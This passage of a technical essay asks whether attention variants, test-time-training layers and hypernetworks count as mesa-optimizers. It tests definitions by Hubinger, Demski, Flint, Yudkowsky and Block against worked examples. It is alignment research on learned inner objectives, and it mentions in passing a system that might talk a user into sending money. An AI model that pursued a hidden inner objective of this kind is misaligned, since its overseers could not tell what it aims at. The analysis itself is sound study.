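With *c* = ½ this is the squared error, apart from a constant, and with *c* = 0 it is the dot-product loss. With *c* = 5 the loss is lowest at *p* = *y*/10, so a model that minimized it would predict a tenth of every target. All these losses have the same slope at *p* = 0, so they all give the same first step. Nothing inside the layer shows whether the aim is to fit the targets or to predict a tenth of them. A step of 0.5 would raise the loss with *c* = 5, so an observer could rule out the second aim, but only by judging the layer's results.

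Stacking layers changes this, because the second layer works with the errors left by the first. These are −1 for both examples, which matches the slope of the squared error but not of the other losses. The implied weights go from (0, 0) to (3, 2) to (2, 1.5), and the summed loss falls from 10 to 1 to 0.125. A deep linear transformer therefore has a series of candidates and feedback on each. It computes only the errors, never the losses, but ordinary gradient descent doesn't need the value of the loss either. Training programs usually compute it so people can monitor progress.

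MesaNet, the layer that solves the regression outright, comes closest to representing an objective in full. It uses both summaries of the examples, the overlaps *A* and the sums *b*, and together they define the squared error up to a constant:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{\top}A\,w - b\cdot w$$

Linear attention keeps only *b*, which gives the slope at zero and nothing else about the loss.

### Loops that engineers wrote

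A TTT layer seems to fit the definition. It searches the possible weights of an inner model by updating them step by step, and one line of its code defines the loss. Engineers wrote that line and the update loop, while training supplies the keys, values and step sizes. In a forum discussion of the 2019 paper, one of its authors explained that systems with hard-coded optimization aren't mesa-optimizers, because the term covers cases where the learned algorithm itself does the optimizing.

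Another participant in that discussion distinguished a policy that *contains* an optimizer from a policy that *is* one. A language model with TTT layers is better described as containing one. The inner loop adjusts a memory but never scores possible next words. The rest of the network reads from that memory and uses the result to predict the next word.

Whether an objective is "explicitly represented" also depends on how a programmer writes the code. For a linear memory with squared-error loss, a programmer can derive the gradient by hand and replace the loss with the delta rule. The layer's outputs stay the same, but the loss no longer appears in the program. It would be odd if simplifying the code meant the layer was no longer an optimizer. A defender of the definition could reasonably reply that the error term still represents the objective, but then stacked linear attention layers would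 also qualify, because their tokens carry the same kind of error.

Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork that turns a document into an adapter, has a clear search space and objective, but only the outer training loop uses them. When the trained system generates an adapter, it doesn't run the adapted model, measure the distillation loss or revise the adapter. It might still improve a draft internally, as in the construction that fits eight gradient steps into one pass, but nobody has checked whether it does.

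| Mechanism | Candidates it produces | Feedback on them | Where the objective is | Did training find the search? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One linear attention layer | One at most | None | Only its slope at zero is present | Training sets little more than the step size |
| Stacked linear attention | One per layer | Errors on each example | In the errors that the tokens carry | Yes |
| TTT layer with squared error | One per token or batch | Errors on recent tokens | In the code, or in the error term | No |
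| MesaNet | Several per token | The remaining error | In *A* and *b* | No |
| Doc-to-LoRA | One, as far as anyone knows | None, as far as anyone knows | In the outer loop | Unknown |

When a mechanism most clearly searches, it is usually because engineers built the search in. The main exception is stacked linear attention, which started a debate.

### The exchange over von Oswald's paper

Readers on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, debated whether von Oswald and colleagues had found mesa-optimizers. A researcher who posts as davidad called their paper "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". One reader disagreed, arguing that the danger comes from systems that judge outputs by their consequences in the world, and that fitting a line to points does not involve such judgments.

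The reply was that the 2019 definition doesn't mention consequences, and that one that did would exclude the gradient descent used in training. The first reader accepted this but said the definition then misses most of what people worry about. Both points seem right. As another comment noted, the result does weaken one argument for not worrying, that internal optimization is too inefficient for a network to learn. The result leaves open whether training favours objectives about the world.

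The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued instead that the transformers fail the definition as written, because they don't explicitly represent an objective. A program that takes derivatives accepts any function and returns its slope, so it turns *x*² into 2*x* and *x*³ into 3*x*². A program that doubles its input also computes the slope of *x*², but it contains nothing about derivatives, and nobody could redirect it to *x*³. The transformers, nostalgebraist wrote, are like the doubling program. One could probably build similar layers for absolute error, but they would have a different slope built in.

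nostalgebraist was willing to say that the layers carry out gradient-descent-on-squared-error, as a single phrase, but not that they carry out gradient descent and happen to apply it to squared error. Calling them optimizers is vacuous, on this view, unless they can adapt to a change of objective. Otherwise every program optimizes something, since we can always choose a function that is highest when the program does what it does. A program that always prints 7 maximizes −(output − 7)².

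The vacuity argument works well against objectives invented afterwards, but the researchers specified squared error in advance, and the trained layer follows it across thousands of new problems. The examples are also part of the objective. If we swap the targets in the running example, the lowest point of the loss moves from (2, 2) to (4, −2), and the layer's step changes from (3, 2) to (3, 1) while its weights stay the same. So the layer already takes part of its objective as input, though it can't change how it counts an error.

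Requiring a program to differentiate arbitrary functions would also be too strict. The gradient program at the start of this report uses a hand-derived formula for the slope of the squared error, so it wouldn't count as an optimizer, even though it repeatedly lowers its error and was the clearest case of the three. The weaker requirement, that a system can adapt to a new objective, is more useful and easier to test.

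nostalgebraist's last point concerns language models. If learning from a prompt includes working out what the objective is, then a layer with a fixed loss can't explain it. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a critique of the same research, raises a similar problem by asking how GPT would determine a loss from a prompt in ordinary language. Von Oswald, who joined the forum thread, limited the claim of a mechanistic understanding to attention-only transformers on simple problems.

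### Three losses in one circuit

The forum post's author accepted that an optimizer should be retargetable, meaning that we can give it a different objective by changing one part and leaving the rest alone. But the author asked whether a circuit would qualify if a prompt could switch it between three losses, or if the switch were a parameter inside the network. The author also asked how much of a circuit one could change before it became a new circuit.

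A small construction helps here. Write $r_i$ for the error that remains on example *i*, the target minus the prediction. For many losses, a gradient step has the form

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\sum_i \varphi(r_i)\,x_i$$

where φ turns each error into the strength of a write. For squared error, φ leaves the error as it is. For absolute error, it keeps only the sign. For a loss that counts just the largest error, it gives the sign for the worst example and zero for the others. Starting from zero in the running example, the three versions reach (3, 2), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5), and predict 7, 2 and 1.5 for the query. They share the products with the inputs and the sum, and differ only in φ.

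This circuit is retargetable in a useful sense, because a fourth loss would need only another φ. A network with three separate circuits could switch among the same three losses and produce identical outputs, but a fourth loss would need a whole new circuit. Retargetability therefore depends less on the number of available objectives than on how much machinery they share. The forum author suspected that there may be no clear cutoff, and the construction doesn't provide one.

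Real linear attention has no separate φ to edit. Its value matrix can double a target or flip its sign, but no matrix can turn both 2 and 4 into 1, so switching to absolute error means adding a nonlinear component to every layer. A model with ten separate layers needs ten identical edits, while a model that applies one layer ten times needs only one, even if the two computed the same function before the edit. The rest of the model may also stop working well, because GD++, the variant that deeper models learn, reshapes the inputs to suit the curvature of the squared error, and absolute error has no such curvature.

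DeltaNet is a clearer example. In its serial form, the layer computes an error and then writes it, so a programmer can insert φ between the two operations without changing anything else. The chunked form instead solves a set of linear equations. If φ keeps only the sign of the error, the equations are no longer linear, and the programmer would need a different algorithm. The two forms return the same outputs for every input, but only the serial one is easy to retarget, so retargetability depends on more than the function the layer computes.

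MesaNet's solver handles any objective that *A* and *b* can express. For instance, an engineer could count the second example twice by adding its contribution to *A* and *b* again. The solver can't handle absolute error, because no choice of *A* and *b* describes it.

A TTT layer passes most easily, since an engineer can rewrite the loss and let automatic differentiation supply the new gradient. The inner loop will then lower the new loss, but this can retarget the inner optimizer without retargeting the model around it. When Hu reversed the sign of the updates in a trained model without retraining it, the inner loop followed the edited objective, but the slow weights couldn't use the result, and the model's predictions became much worse.

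Doc-to-LoRA fails the test because its distillation loss isn't present when it writes an adapter. Editing that loss has no effect until someone retrains the hypernetwork. Text-to-LoRA takes a description of a task, so a user can give it a new goal by changing the description, though probably only within the range of tasks it was trained on. MEND is in between, because it computes an ordinary gradient, which would change with the loss, but then applies a correction that was fitted to the old loss during training.

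### An objective that survives reversal

Hu's trained model collapsed under the reversed objective, but when Liu and colleagues reversed the objective and then retrained their language model, it did slightly better than before. This is a problem for any definition that depends on reading the objective inside a system. The inner loss was explicit and an engineer could edit it, yet replacing it with its opposite made no important difference after retraining.

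The sign symmetry described earlier explains how this can happen. Training sets the value vectors and can flip their signs when the loss changes sign, so the loss in the code is only part of the objective. The slow weights determine the rest, and reversing both parts changes only the notation.

On this account the result doesn't refute retargetability, which requires the rest of the machinery to stay fixed. Retraining tests whether the outer loop can compensate for an edit, and here it could. The result is a problem for "explicitly represented", because someone who read the loss in the ascending model's code would conclude that the memory learns to disagree with its targets, although the layer might behave exactly like one that learns to agree. The code is more informative with squared error, because the prediction term breaks the symmetry, and in Hu's small models ascent remained worse after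 retraining.

Some alignment researchers hope to find a general search process inside a trained model and point it at a goal of their choosing. Critics reply that most of the work may lie in generating the options, so changing the objective would accomplish less than it seems. One defender conceded much of this. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, searches over whole moves rather than tiny muscle movements, and much of its success comes from having such meaningful options. TTT layers are similar in that the inner loss only requires the memory to associate keys with values, while the slow weights determine what the keys and values are.

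### Selection and control

The 2019 definition also leaves out much of what people ordinarily call optimization. Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* (2019), written in response to it, divides optimization into two kinds. A selection process can construct any candidate, get feedback on it and try again, and only its final choice matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile in flight, follows a single path without being able to try others first, and every action along it counts.

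The 2019 definition covers selection and excludes control. It was meant to exclude bottle caps, but Demski points out that it also excludes thermostats, plants and probably guided missiles, which may steer by fixed formulas even if they model the target's position. A chess program is a controller, since every move in the game counts, but it chooses each move by selection. Demski thinks systems start to look like agents somewhere before the stage where they use selection to control.

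The delta rule is easier to classify in these terms. A DeltaNet layer reads each token once and has to answer queries along the way. Like a thermostat, it measures how far its prediction is from the target and writes a correction. Additive linear attention has no such feedback, so it writes each update without checking what its memory already predicts. MesaNet is built like the chess program, with a solver that works through candidates before each answer.

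Demski also considers a search in which evaluating a candidate would take infinite resources. Such a search can't reject candidates, so it has to output a single good one. This describes a hypernetwork rather well. Doc-to-LoRA can't check its adapter, so the adapter's quality must come entirely from what Doc-to-LoRA learned beforehand. If an engineer trained several hypernetworks and, for each document, kept the adapter with the lowest distillation loss, the combined system would be doing selection, although no individual hypernetwork had changed.

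Demski proposed no formal criterion for distinguishing selection from control, after trying several that didn't quite work. One was that selection is offline, so that only the end result matters, while control is online. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it is clearly selection but runs continuously in the real world. By the end of the essay, Demski suspected that the two terms may distinguish kinds of analysis more than kinds of object. We treat a system as selection when we look for candidates and scores inside it, and as control when we ask how well it does in its environment.

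In *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control* (2020), Demski applied the distinction to trained models. A mesa-searcher runs an explicit search, and a mesa-controller pursues a goal without one. Much of the discussion that followed was about networks that learn, with their weights frozen, to try several slot machines and then stick with the one that pays best. One reader found this unremarkable because any sensible policy depends on what it observes, and nobody says a Pong program is learning when it responds to the ball.

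Demski answered that learning a task and learning to learn lie on a spectrum. The Pong program is near one end. Where a language model falls on this spectrum matters for safety, because a model that only recognizes which familiar task it faces is tightly constrained by its training data, while one that learns on the fly is much less constrained. Von Oswald's small transformers do learn something new from each prompt, but only the solution to a simple regression problem.

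Hubinger offered a reason to expect movement along the spectrum. In reinforcement learning, where training rewards a model for its actions, the weights can't change in response to an action until the model has taken it. If acting well requires learning something first, the model has to do that learning itself. An opponent replied that responding cleverly to new observations doesn't have to resemble a learning algorithm, and the two eventually agreed that part of their dispute was about the meaning of "learning".

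### Attention as a search

One group of alignment researchers argues that it isn't meaningful to ask whether transformers "truly" mesa-optimize. They note that attention could be described as search because it scans many inputs and reweights them. They think this description might technically satisfy the 2019 definition but is an unhelpful way to think about transformers.

A softmax layer satisfies the definition surprisingly well. The one in the running example has two candidates, the stored examples. It scores them against the query, getting 1 and 3, and gives them 12% and 88% of the weight. It therefore has a search space, an explicit score and a comparison of candidates. It is also retargetable, since changing only the query, from (1, 2) to (1, −2), changes the scores to 1 and −1 and reverses the preference. By these standards, looking up an example is a clearer case of optimization than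 the gradient step that the linear version of the same layer computes.

An attention head can also do a nontrivial amount of selection. Measured in bits, as Hubinger and colleagues do, a head that picks one token out of 4,096 does 12 bits of search. But every candidate is already in the input, and the head can't build a better one or use the scores to decide what to try next. Demski counts this kind of filter as the most basic form of selection, and a weak one, because it allows only one round.

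The same researchers expect trained networks to contain a mixture of heuristics instead of a clean search algorithm. They compare a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster's instincts came from years of explicit search and approximate its results, but the grandmaster does no searching in that second. They think repeating a procedure in a transformer wastes space, because the number of layers is fixed and, unless the layers share weights, each layer that repeats the procedure needs its own copy.

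One reply was that networks can pack many functions into each layer, so they have room for the copies. It also cited work by Garg and colleagues, whose 12-layer transformers learned small neural networks from examples in a prompt about as well as 5,000 steps of gradient descent did. Averaging the nearest examples couldn't explain that performance. This is good evidence for a fairly general learning method, but the evidence is only a match between scores. Since 12 layers can't carry out 5,000 steps one at a time, the method must be faster than plain gradient descent.

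The researchers also made testable predictions. One was that a network trained on the knapsack problem, which is to choose items with the highest total value without exceeding a weight limit, wouldn't rediscover either of the standard textbook algorithms. A critic expected that a network with more layers than the maximum weight could, because the usual method builds its answer one stage at a time. One of the researchers said that finding such an algorithm in a trained network would change their view of mesa-optimization quite a bit.

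Another of their predictions amounts to a retargetability test for language models. The same tree search can play both chess and Go if given different rules and a different goal, but they expect a language model to use different circuits for the two games. Finding one circuit used for both games would be much better evidence of an internal search than good play at either.

The limit on depth applies to a single pass. A model that writes out its reasoning can propose a move, criticize it in the next sentence and try another, for as long as it keeps writing. The candidates and their evaluations are in the text, so a researcher who examined only the layers could miss the search.

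## Definitions that look at behaviour

A definition based on results doesn't require finding a search, whether in a model's layers or in the text it writes. Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and keeps doing so when disturbed along the way. A ball that rolls back to the bottom of a valley after a push is a weak example. A team building a house is a stronger one, because they will replace a wall that somebody removes.

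### Recovering from a disturbance

Flint's main software example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by taking gradient steps on $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the guess during a run, the next step starts from the new value and the program still reaches the right answer. Most programs would crash or return something wrong. Flint slightly overstates this recovery, because overwriting the guess with −1 sends the program to the negative root, and overwriting it with 0, where the slope is zero, stops it. But the definition only requires recovery within a limited range of states. A satellite doesn't meet the definition, because a push puts it in a new orbit and nothing brings it back.

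We can disturb the layers in the running example in the same way. The example has inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1), targets 2 and 4, query (1, 2) and step size 0.5, and an exact fit predicts 6 for the query. After the first example, the memory is (1, 0) under both linear attention and the delta rule. Suppose we add 4 to its first entry, making it (5, 0), and then let the layer process the second example.

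Linear attention still adds (2, 2), so it ends at (7, 2) instead of (3, 2) and predicts 11 instead of 7. The memory stays off by exactly 4 however many examples follow, so the layer, like the satellite, does not correct the error.

The memory now predicts 5 for the second input, whose target is 4. The delta rule writes a correction of (−0.5, −0.5), which brings the memory to (4.5, −0.5) and its final prediction to 3.5 instead of 5.5. This removes the part of the disturbance that affects the current key and leaves the rest. If the layer reread both examples, each further pass would remove a quarter of the remaining error, and after ten more passes the prediction would be 5.86. A real DeltaNet layer reads each token once, so it recovers only to the extent that later keys overlap with the disturbance.

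A system can also recover from a disturbance without correcting any errors. If linear attention shrinks its memory by 10% before each write, only 12% of the disturbance remains after 20 tokens, although the layer never compares a prediction with a target. The disturbance fades because everything already in memory shrinks at the same rate.

Deep linear transformers are a more awkward case. After one layer of the construction from Proposition 1, the examples' slots hold the remaining errors, −1 and −1, and the query's slot holds −7, the prediction with its sign flipped. If we add 4 to the first example's slot, the later layers treat the altered number as the error to remove, in effect changing the first target to 6. With enough layers, the prediction then approaches 2 instead of 6. Adding 4 to the query's slot also makes the prediction approach 2, because later layers add to that slot without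 using its contents. The network recovers only if we change all three slots to match some change of weights. For instance, lowering each slot by 4 corresponds to adding 4 to the first weight.

A gradient-descent program that stores its weights and rereads the examples recovers from any change to those weights. Without a disturbance, it computes the same function as the transformer. So Flint's test depends on implementation when the disturbance changes the system's internal state, although it looks like a test of behaviour.

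The definition can also exclude systems that are very good at optimizing. MesaNet's solver, the conjugate gradient method, normally keeps a running record of the remaining error instead of recomputing it from the current weights. If we add 4 to the first weight after one iteration, the next iteration makes the same correction it would have made anyway and ends at (6, 2), which predicts 10. This answer would be wrong, although MesaNet would solve the problem afresh at the next token. A program that solved the equations algebraically in one step would have no intermediate guess to disturb.

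### Measuring the outcome in bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), ignores the path and measures how small a target the system hit. We need a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way to measure the size of a set of them. Optimization power is then

$$\log_2\frac{\text{size of the whole outcome space}}{\text{size of the part at least as good as the outcome reached}}$$

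A one-in-a-million outcome counts as about 20 bits. Flint contrasts this measure with the 2020 definition, which is about robustness rather than how improbable the final state is.

To apply the measure to the running example, let the outcomes be all pairs of weights between −10 and 10, which form a square of area 400. We rank them by their loss, which is half the squared error summed over the examples. The pairs with a loss of at most *L* fill an ellipse of area 2π*L*, so the power is log₂(400 / (2π*L*)).

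| Weights | How they arise | Loss | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | No update | 10 | 2.7 |
| (3, 2) | Linear attention | 1 | 6.0 |
| (2.5, 1.5) | Delta rule | 0.125 | 9.0 |
| (2, 2) | Exact solution | 0 | No limit |

Doing nothing scores 2.7 bits, because zero is a better guess than most pairs in the square. Letting the weights range from −20 to 20 would add 2 bits to every finite score but wouldn't change the delta rule's three-bit lead over linear attention, so differences between systems mean more here than the scores themselves. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes the baseline explicit by including a default distribution, which can represent our beliefs about what would happen if we didn't act.

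Two systems that compute the same function get the same score, whatever happens inside them. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that the measure ignores how many trials a process needs. Another reader later distinguished between power, which we can observe from a system's effects, and effort, which depends on the particular search.

Yudkowsky also sets two conditions for describing something as an optimizer. First, naming a goal must give us more information about the system's behaviour than we need to specify the goal. This answers the objection that every program maximizes something, because a goal invented to fit the outputs takes at least as much information to specify as it provides. Second, there must be no better description that doesn't mention optimization. For example, we shouldn't describe a coin that always lands heads as an optimizer, because we can simply say that it always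 lands heads.

The second condition is hard to apply to small networks. We can predict a linear attention layer's output exactly by multiplying each target by its score and adding the results, so we don't need to mention optimization. But we can also predict the gradient-descent program exactly from its code. Yudkowsky accepts that the condition depends on the observer, and that a sufficiently powerful mind might not need to describe even people in terms of goals.

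### Bottle caps and livers

In *Bottle caps aren't optimisers* (2018), Daniel Filan argued that definitions of this kind count things that aren't optimizers. He criticized the idea that a system optimizes an objective if the objective ends up much higher than it would if the system were absent or acted randomly. A bottle cap meets this definition, since much more water stays in the bottle with the cap than without it. Filan credits the example to Abram Demski, and Hubinger and colleagues later used it to motivate their definition in terms of internal search.

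Filan concedes the cap isn't a strong counterexample to Yudkowsky's version, because "a rigid object of this shape" describes it more simply than any goal does. His other example is his liver, which is complicated and hard to describe. Without it he would die and stop earning money, so it raises his bank balance enormously, but it seems wrong to say the liver optimizes his bank balance.

Flint replies that the cap fails the 2020 definition because the system only stays in its target states. If we take a water molecule out of the bottle, the cap doesn't bring it back. For the liver, Flint thinks we should ask whether the whole system optimizes, not which part of it does. A person earning money is part of an optimizing system, but asking whether the liver is the optimizer is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. This answer works for the liver example, but it is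 less helpful to an engineer who has to decide which component of a model to inspect.

A reader of Filan's post suggested that the cap and the liver are both *downstream* from an optimizer. An inventor designed the cap, and evolution shaped the liver. Filan replied that, under this wording, the earth's crust would be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be far fewer Holiday Inns without the crust. The reader then added the requirement that the optimizer actually helped cause the system. The amended category fits hypernetworks well. Doc-to-LoRA's adapters have a much lower distillation loss than random ones would, because gradient descent trained the network that writes them.

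In his post, Yudkowsky makes a similar distinction about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Its programmers optimized once, to build the machine, while the machine had to optimize separately in each game. Building Doc-to-LoRA also took one-time optimization, but no one has yet tested whether it optimizes for each document.

Filan wanted a definition that depends on a system's internal details and can be checked from the source code without running it. In a later review of the post, he wrote that nobody had developed one, as far as he knew. *Defining optimization*, a page on a research group's wiki, still lists it as a core research problem and notes that even a good definition might not let us classify systems in practice.

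### A lookup table that can hold a conversation

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), argued more generally for looking inside a system. He imagined programmers listing every conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. Each time a person types a sentence, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. The machine can answer anything sensibly for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

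Block's reasoning doesn't apply to every system that owes its abilities to a designer. He says that if engineers build in general methods of learning or problem solving, the resulting intelligence belongs to the machine. A hypernetwork isn't a lookup table just because it owes most of its ability to training, since it can write an adapter for a document nobody has seen before, without replaying a stored answer.

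The obvious objection to Block's machine is its size. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains 100 sentences, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) gives more weight to the growth in size. The machine's lookup table is finite for any fixed length of conversation, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with that length.

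Block argues that requiring an intelligent system not to need exponentially growing resources concedes his point, since this is a condition on how the system works. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) accepts that the lookup table is logically possible but argues that a conversation can still provide evidence about whether a system meets this condition. If no physical machine could store the table, anything that passes a long enough test must be doing something other than looking up answers.

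"Long enough" is less than a minute. Shieber's *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014) assumes speech at 200 words a minute, with 5 bits of information per word. Each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A store the size of the universe, with one bit in every Planck volume (a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across), would cover 36.6 seconds of conversation. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the store reduces this to 26.9 seconds. At a more realistic density of one terabit per cubic centimetre, a store one mile in radius would cover 5.6 seconds.

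Other replies dispute what the example shows. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test* (2014) argues that the table must be exhaustive and that sentient beings must not create it by acting out the replies. The second condition excludes the programmers, to whom Block attributes the machine's apparent intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

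The size argument applies to small networks too. Von Oswald and colleagues' regression problems contain 120 numbers each, including the query. If each number has 16 bits, a table of answers needs about 10⁵⁷⁸ rows, while Shieber's universe-sized store holds about 5 × 10¹⁸³ bits. One linear attention layer replaces the table with 484 weights. If a system this small gives good answers to arbitrary new problems, it can't be retrieving them from a list. But its size doesn't show that it searches, since this layer hardly searches at all.

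Even a lookup table can pass Flint's test. Suppose a table contains the best chess move for every position. If someone moves a piece during the game, the table still supplies the best move for the new position, and the game continues towards a win if one is still possible. The board and the table together recover from the disturbance. For disturbances from outside the player, passing the test therefore depends only on the function that the player computes. If someone alters a row of the table instead, nothing repairs it. Flint calls such systems dualistic because a separate part does the optimizing. They may tolerate changes to what they act on but be fragile to changes in that part.

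### When the inside matters if the function is fixed

Block asks whether the word "intelligent" applies to his machine. For safety, the more pressing question is what a system will do, and the function it computes matters much more for answering that.

Suppose two systems give the same output for every possible input, where the input includes everything the system has read so far. (If they make random choices, suppose they give each output with the same probability.) No input-output test can distinguish them, and they have the same effects through their outputs. Given the same initial input, they produce the same output, so the people and machines around them respond in the same way and supply the same next input, and so on. If one would talk a user into sending money, so would the other, even if one searches through plans and the other is one of Block's tables.

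The equality has to hold on real hardware as well as in theory. Rounding to 16 bits alone changed some of the tokens produced by Goldwaser and colleagues' patched Gemma model.

Even when the function is fixed, the implementation can matter if someone later edits the system, or if an accident or sabotage changes it. For example, the serial form of DeltaNet is easy to retarget, but the equivalent chunked form is not. As the disturbed slots showed, a change inside the deep linear transformer can permanently alter its answer, whereas the equivalent gradient-descent program would correct the error.

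Further training can also separate systems that initially behave identically. In Proposition 1, doubling one product of matrices and halving the other leaves the layer's function unchanged. Suppose each product is a single number and the layer's output is the two numbers multiplied together. The pairs (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) then both give 1. If the slope of the loss with respect to the output is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one training step changes the pairs to (1.1, 1.1) and (2.05, 0.7), which give 1.21 and about 1.44. Some differences in implementation don't have this effect. The ascending and descending TTT layers in Hu's symmetry differ only in the signs of some weights, so ordinary gradient descent keeps them matched.

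A system may also get more computing steps than it had when we compared it with another. Take a program that performs one gradient step and a table that stores the program's answers. Both predict 7 in the running example. With another step, the program predicts 5, and with more it approaches 6, while the table has nothing further to compute. Trained systems vary too. Von Oswald and colleagues' one-layer transformers improved when repeated with smaller updates, while the hypernetwork CLIK did worse when it had to revise its own adapters. The difference matters for any model that users can pay to run longer.

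How hard a system is to inspect also depends on its implementation. Nobody could check a table with 10⁵⁷⁸ rows one by one, but Lutz and colleagues reduced each layer of their linear transformers to three numbers and read an update rule from them. With that rule, we can make predictions about inputs that nobody has tried. A readable implementation can still mislead us. For example, the reversed loss in Liu and colleagues' retrained TTT layers could do so.

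Researchers usually know only that two systems agree on the kinds of input they tested. On unfamiliar inputs, different implementations can produce different outputs. For example, Doc-to-LoRA did well on ordinary SQuAD passages, but when the document was a single general instruction, its adapter roughly halved Gemma's score, while distillation by gradient descent did not lower it.

Most of the original concern about mesa-optimizers is of this kind. In the maze example, tests with only red doors can't show whether an agent seeks doors or red objects. Examining the agent's internals could reveal which objective it uses. Finding only that the agent runs a search would be less useful, because either kind of agent might run one.

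The table below applies the main internal and behavioural criteria to the mechanisms in this report. The row for trained transformers covers only the deep linear models trained on regression, because the evidence for language models is much weaker.

| System | Feedback on its candidates | New objective by editing one part | Recovery when someone changes its weights or memory | Results on new problems |
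|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | None | No | None without decay | One layer removes about half the squared error in regression |
| Delta-rule layer | The error on each new token | Yes in serial form, no in chunked form | Partial, where later keys overlap with the change | Better text prediction than linear attention |
| TTT layer | Errors on recent tokens, if it uses squared error | Yes, for the inner loop | Partial with squared error, none with a linear memory and dot-product loss | Useful to the model, but a lower inner loss can make predictions worse |
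| Trained transformer | Errors passed between layers | No, unless the layers share weights | Only from changes that match a change of weights | Accurate in regression, less predictable far from the training range |
| Hypernetwork | None known | No, it needs retraining | None after it writes the adapter | Good on familiar kinds of document, weaker elsewhere |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | The loss slope at every step | Yes, by changing the loss | Yes, within limits, while training continues | Depends on the data and the number of steps |
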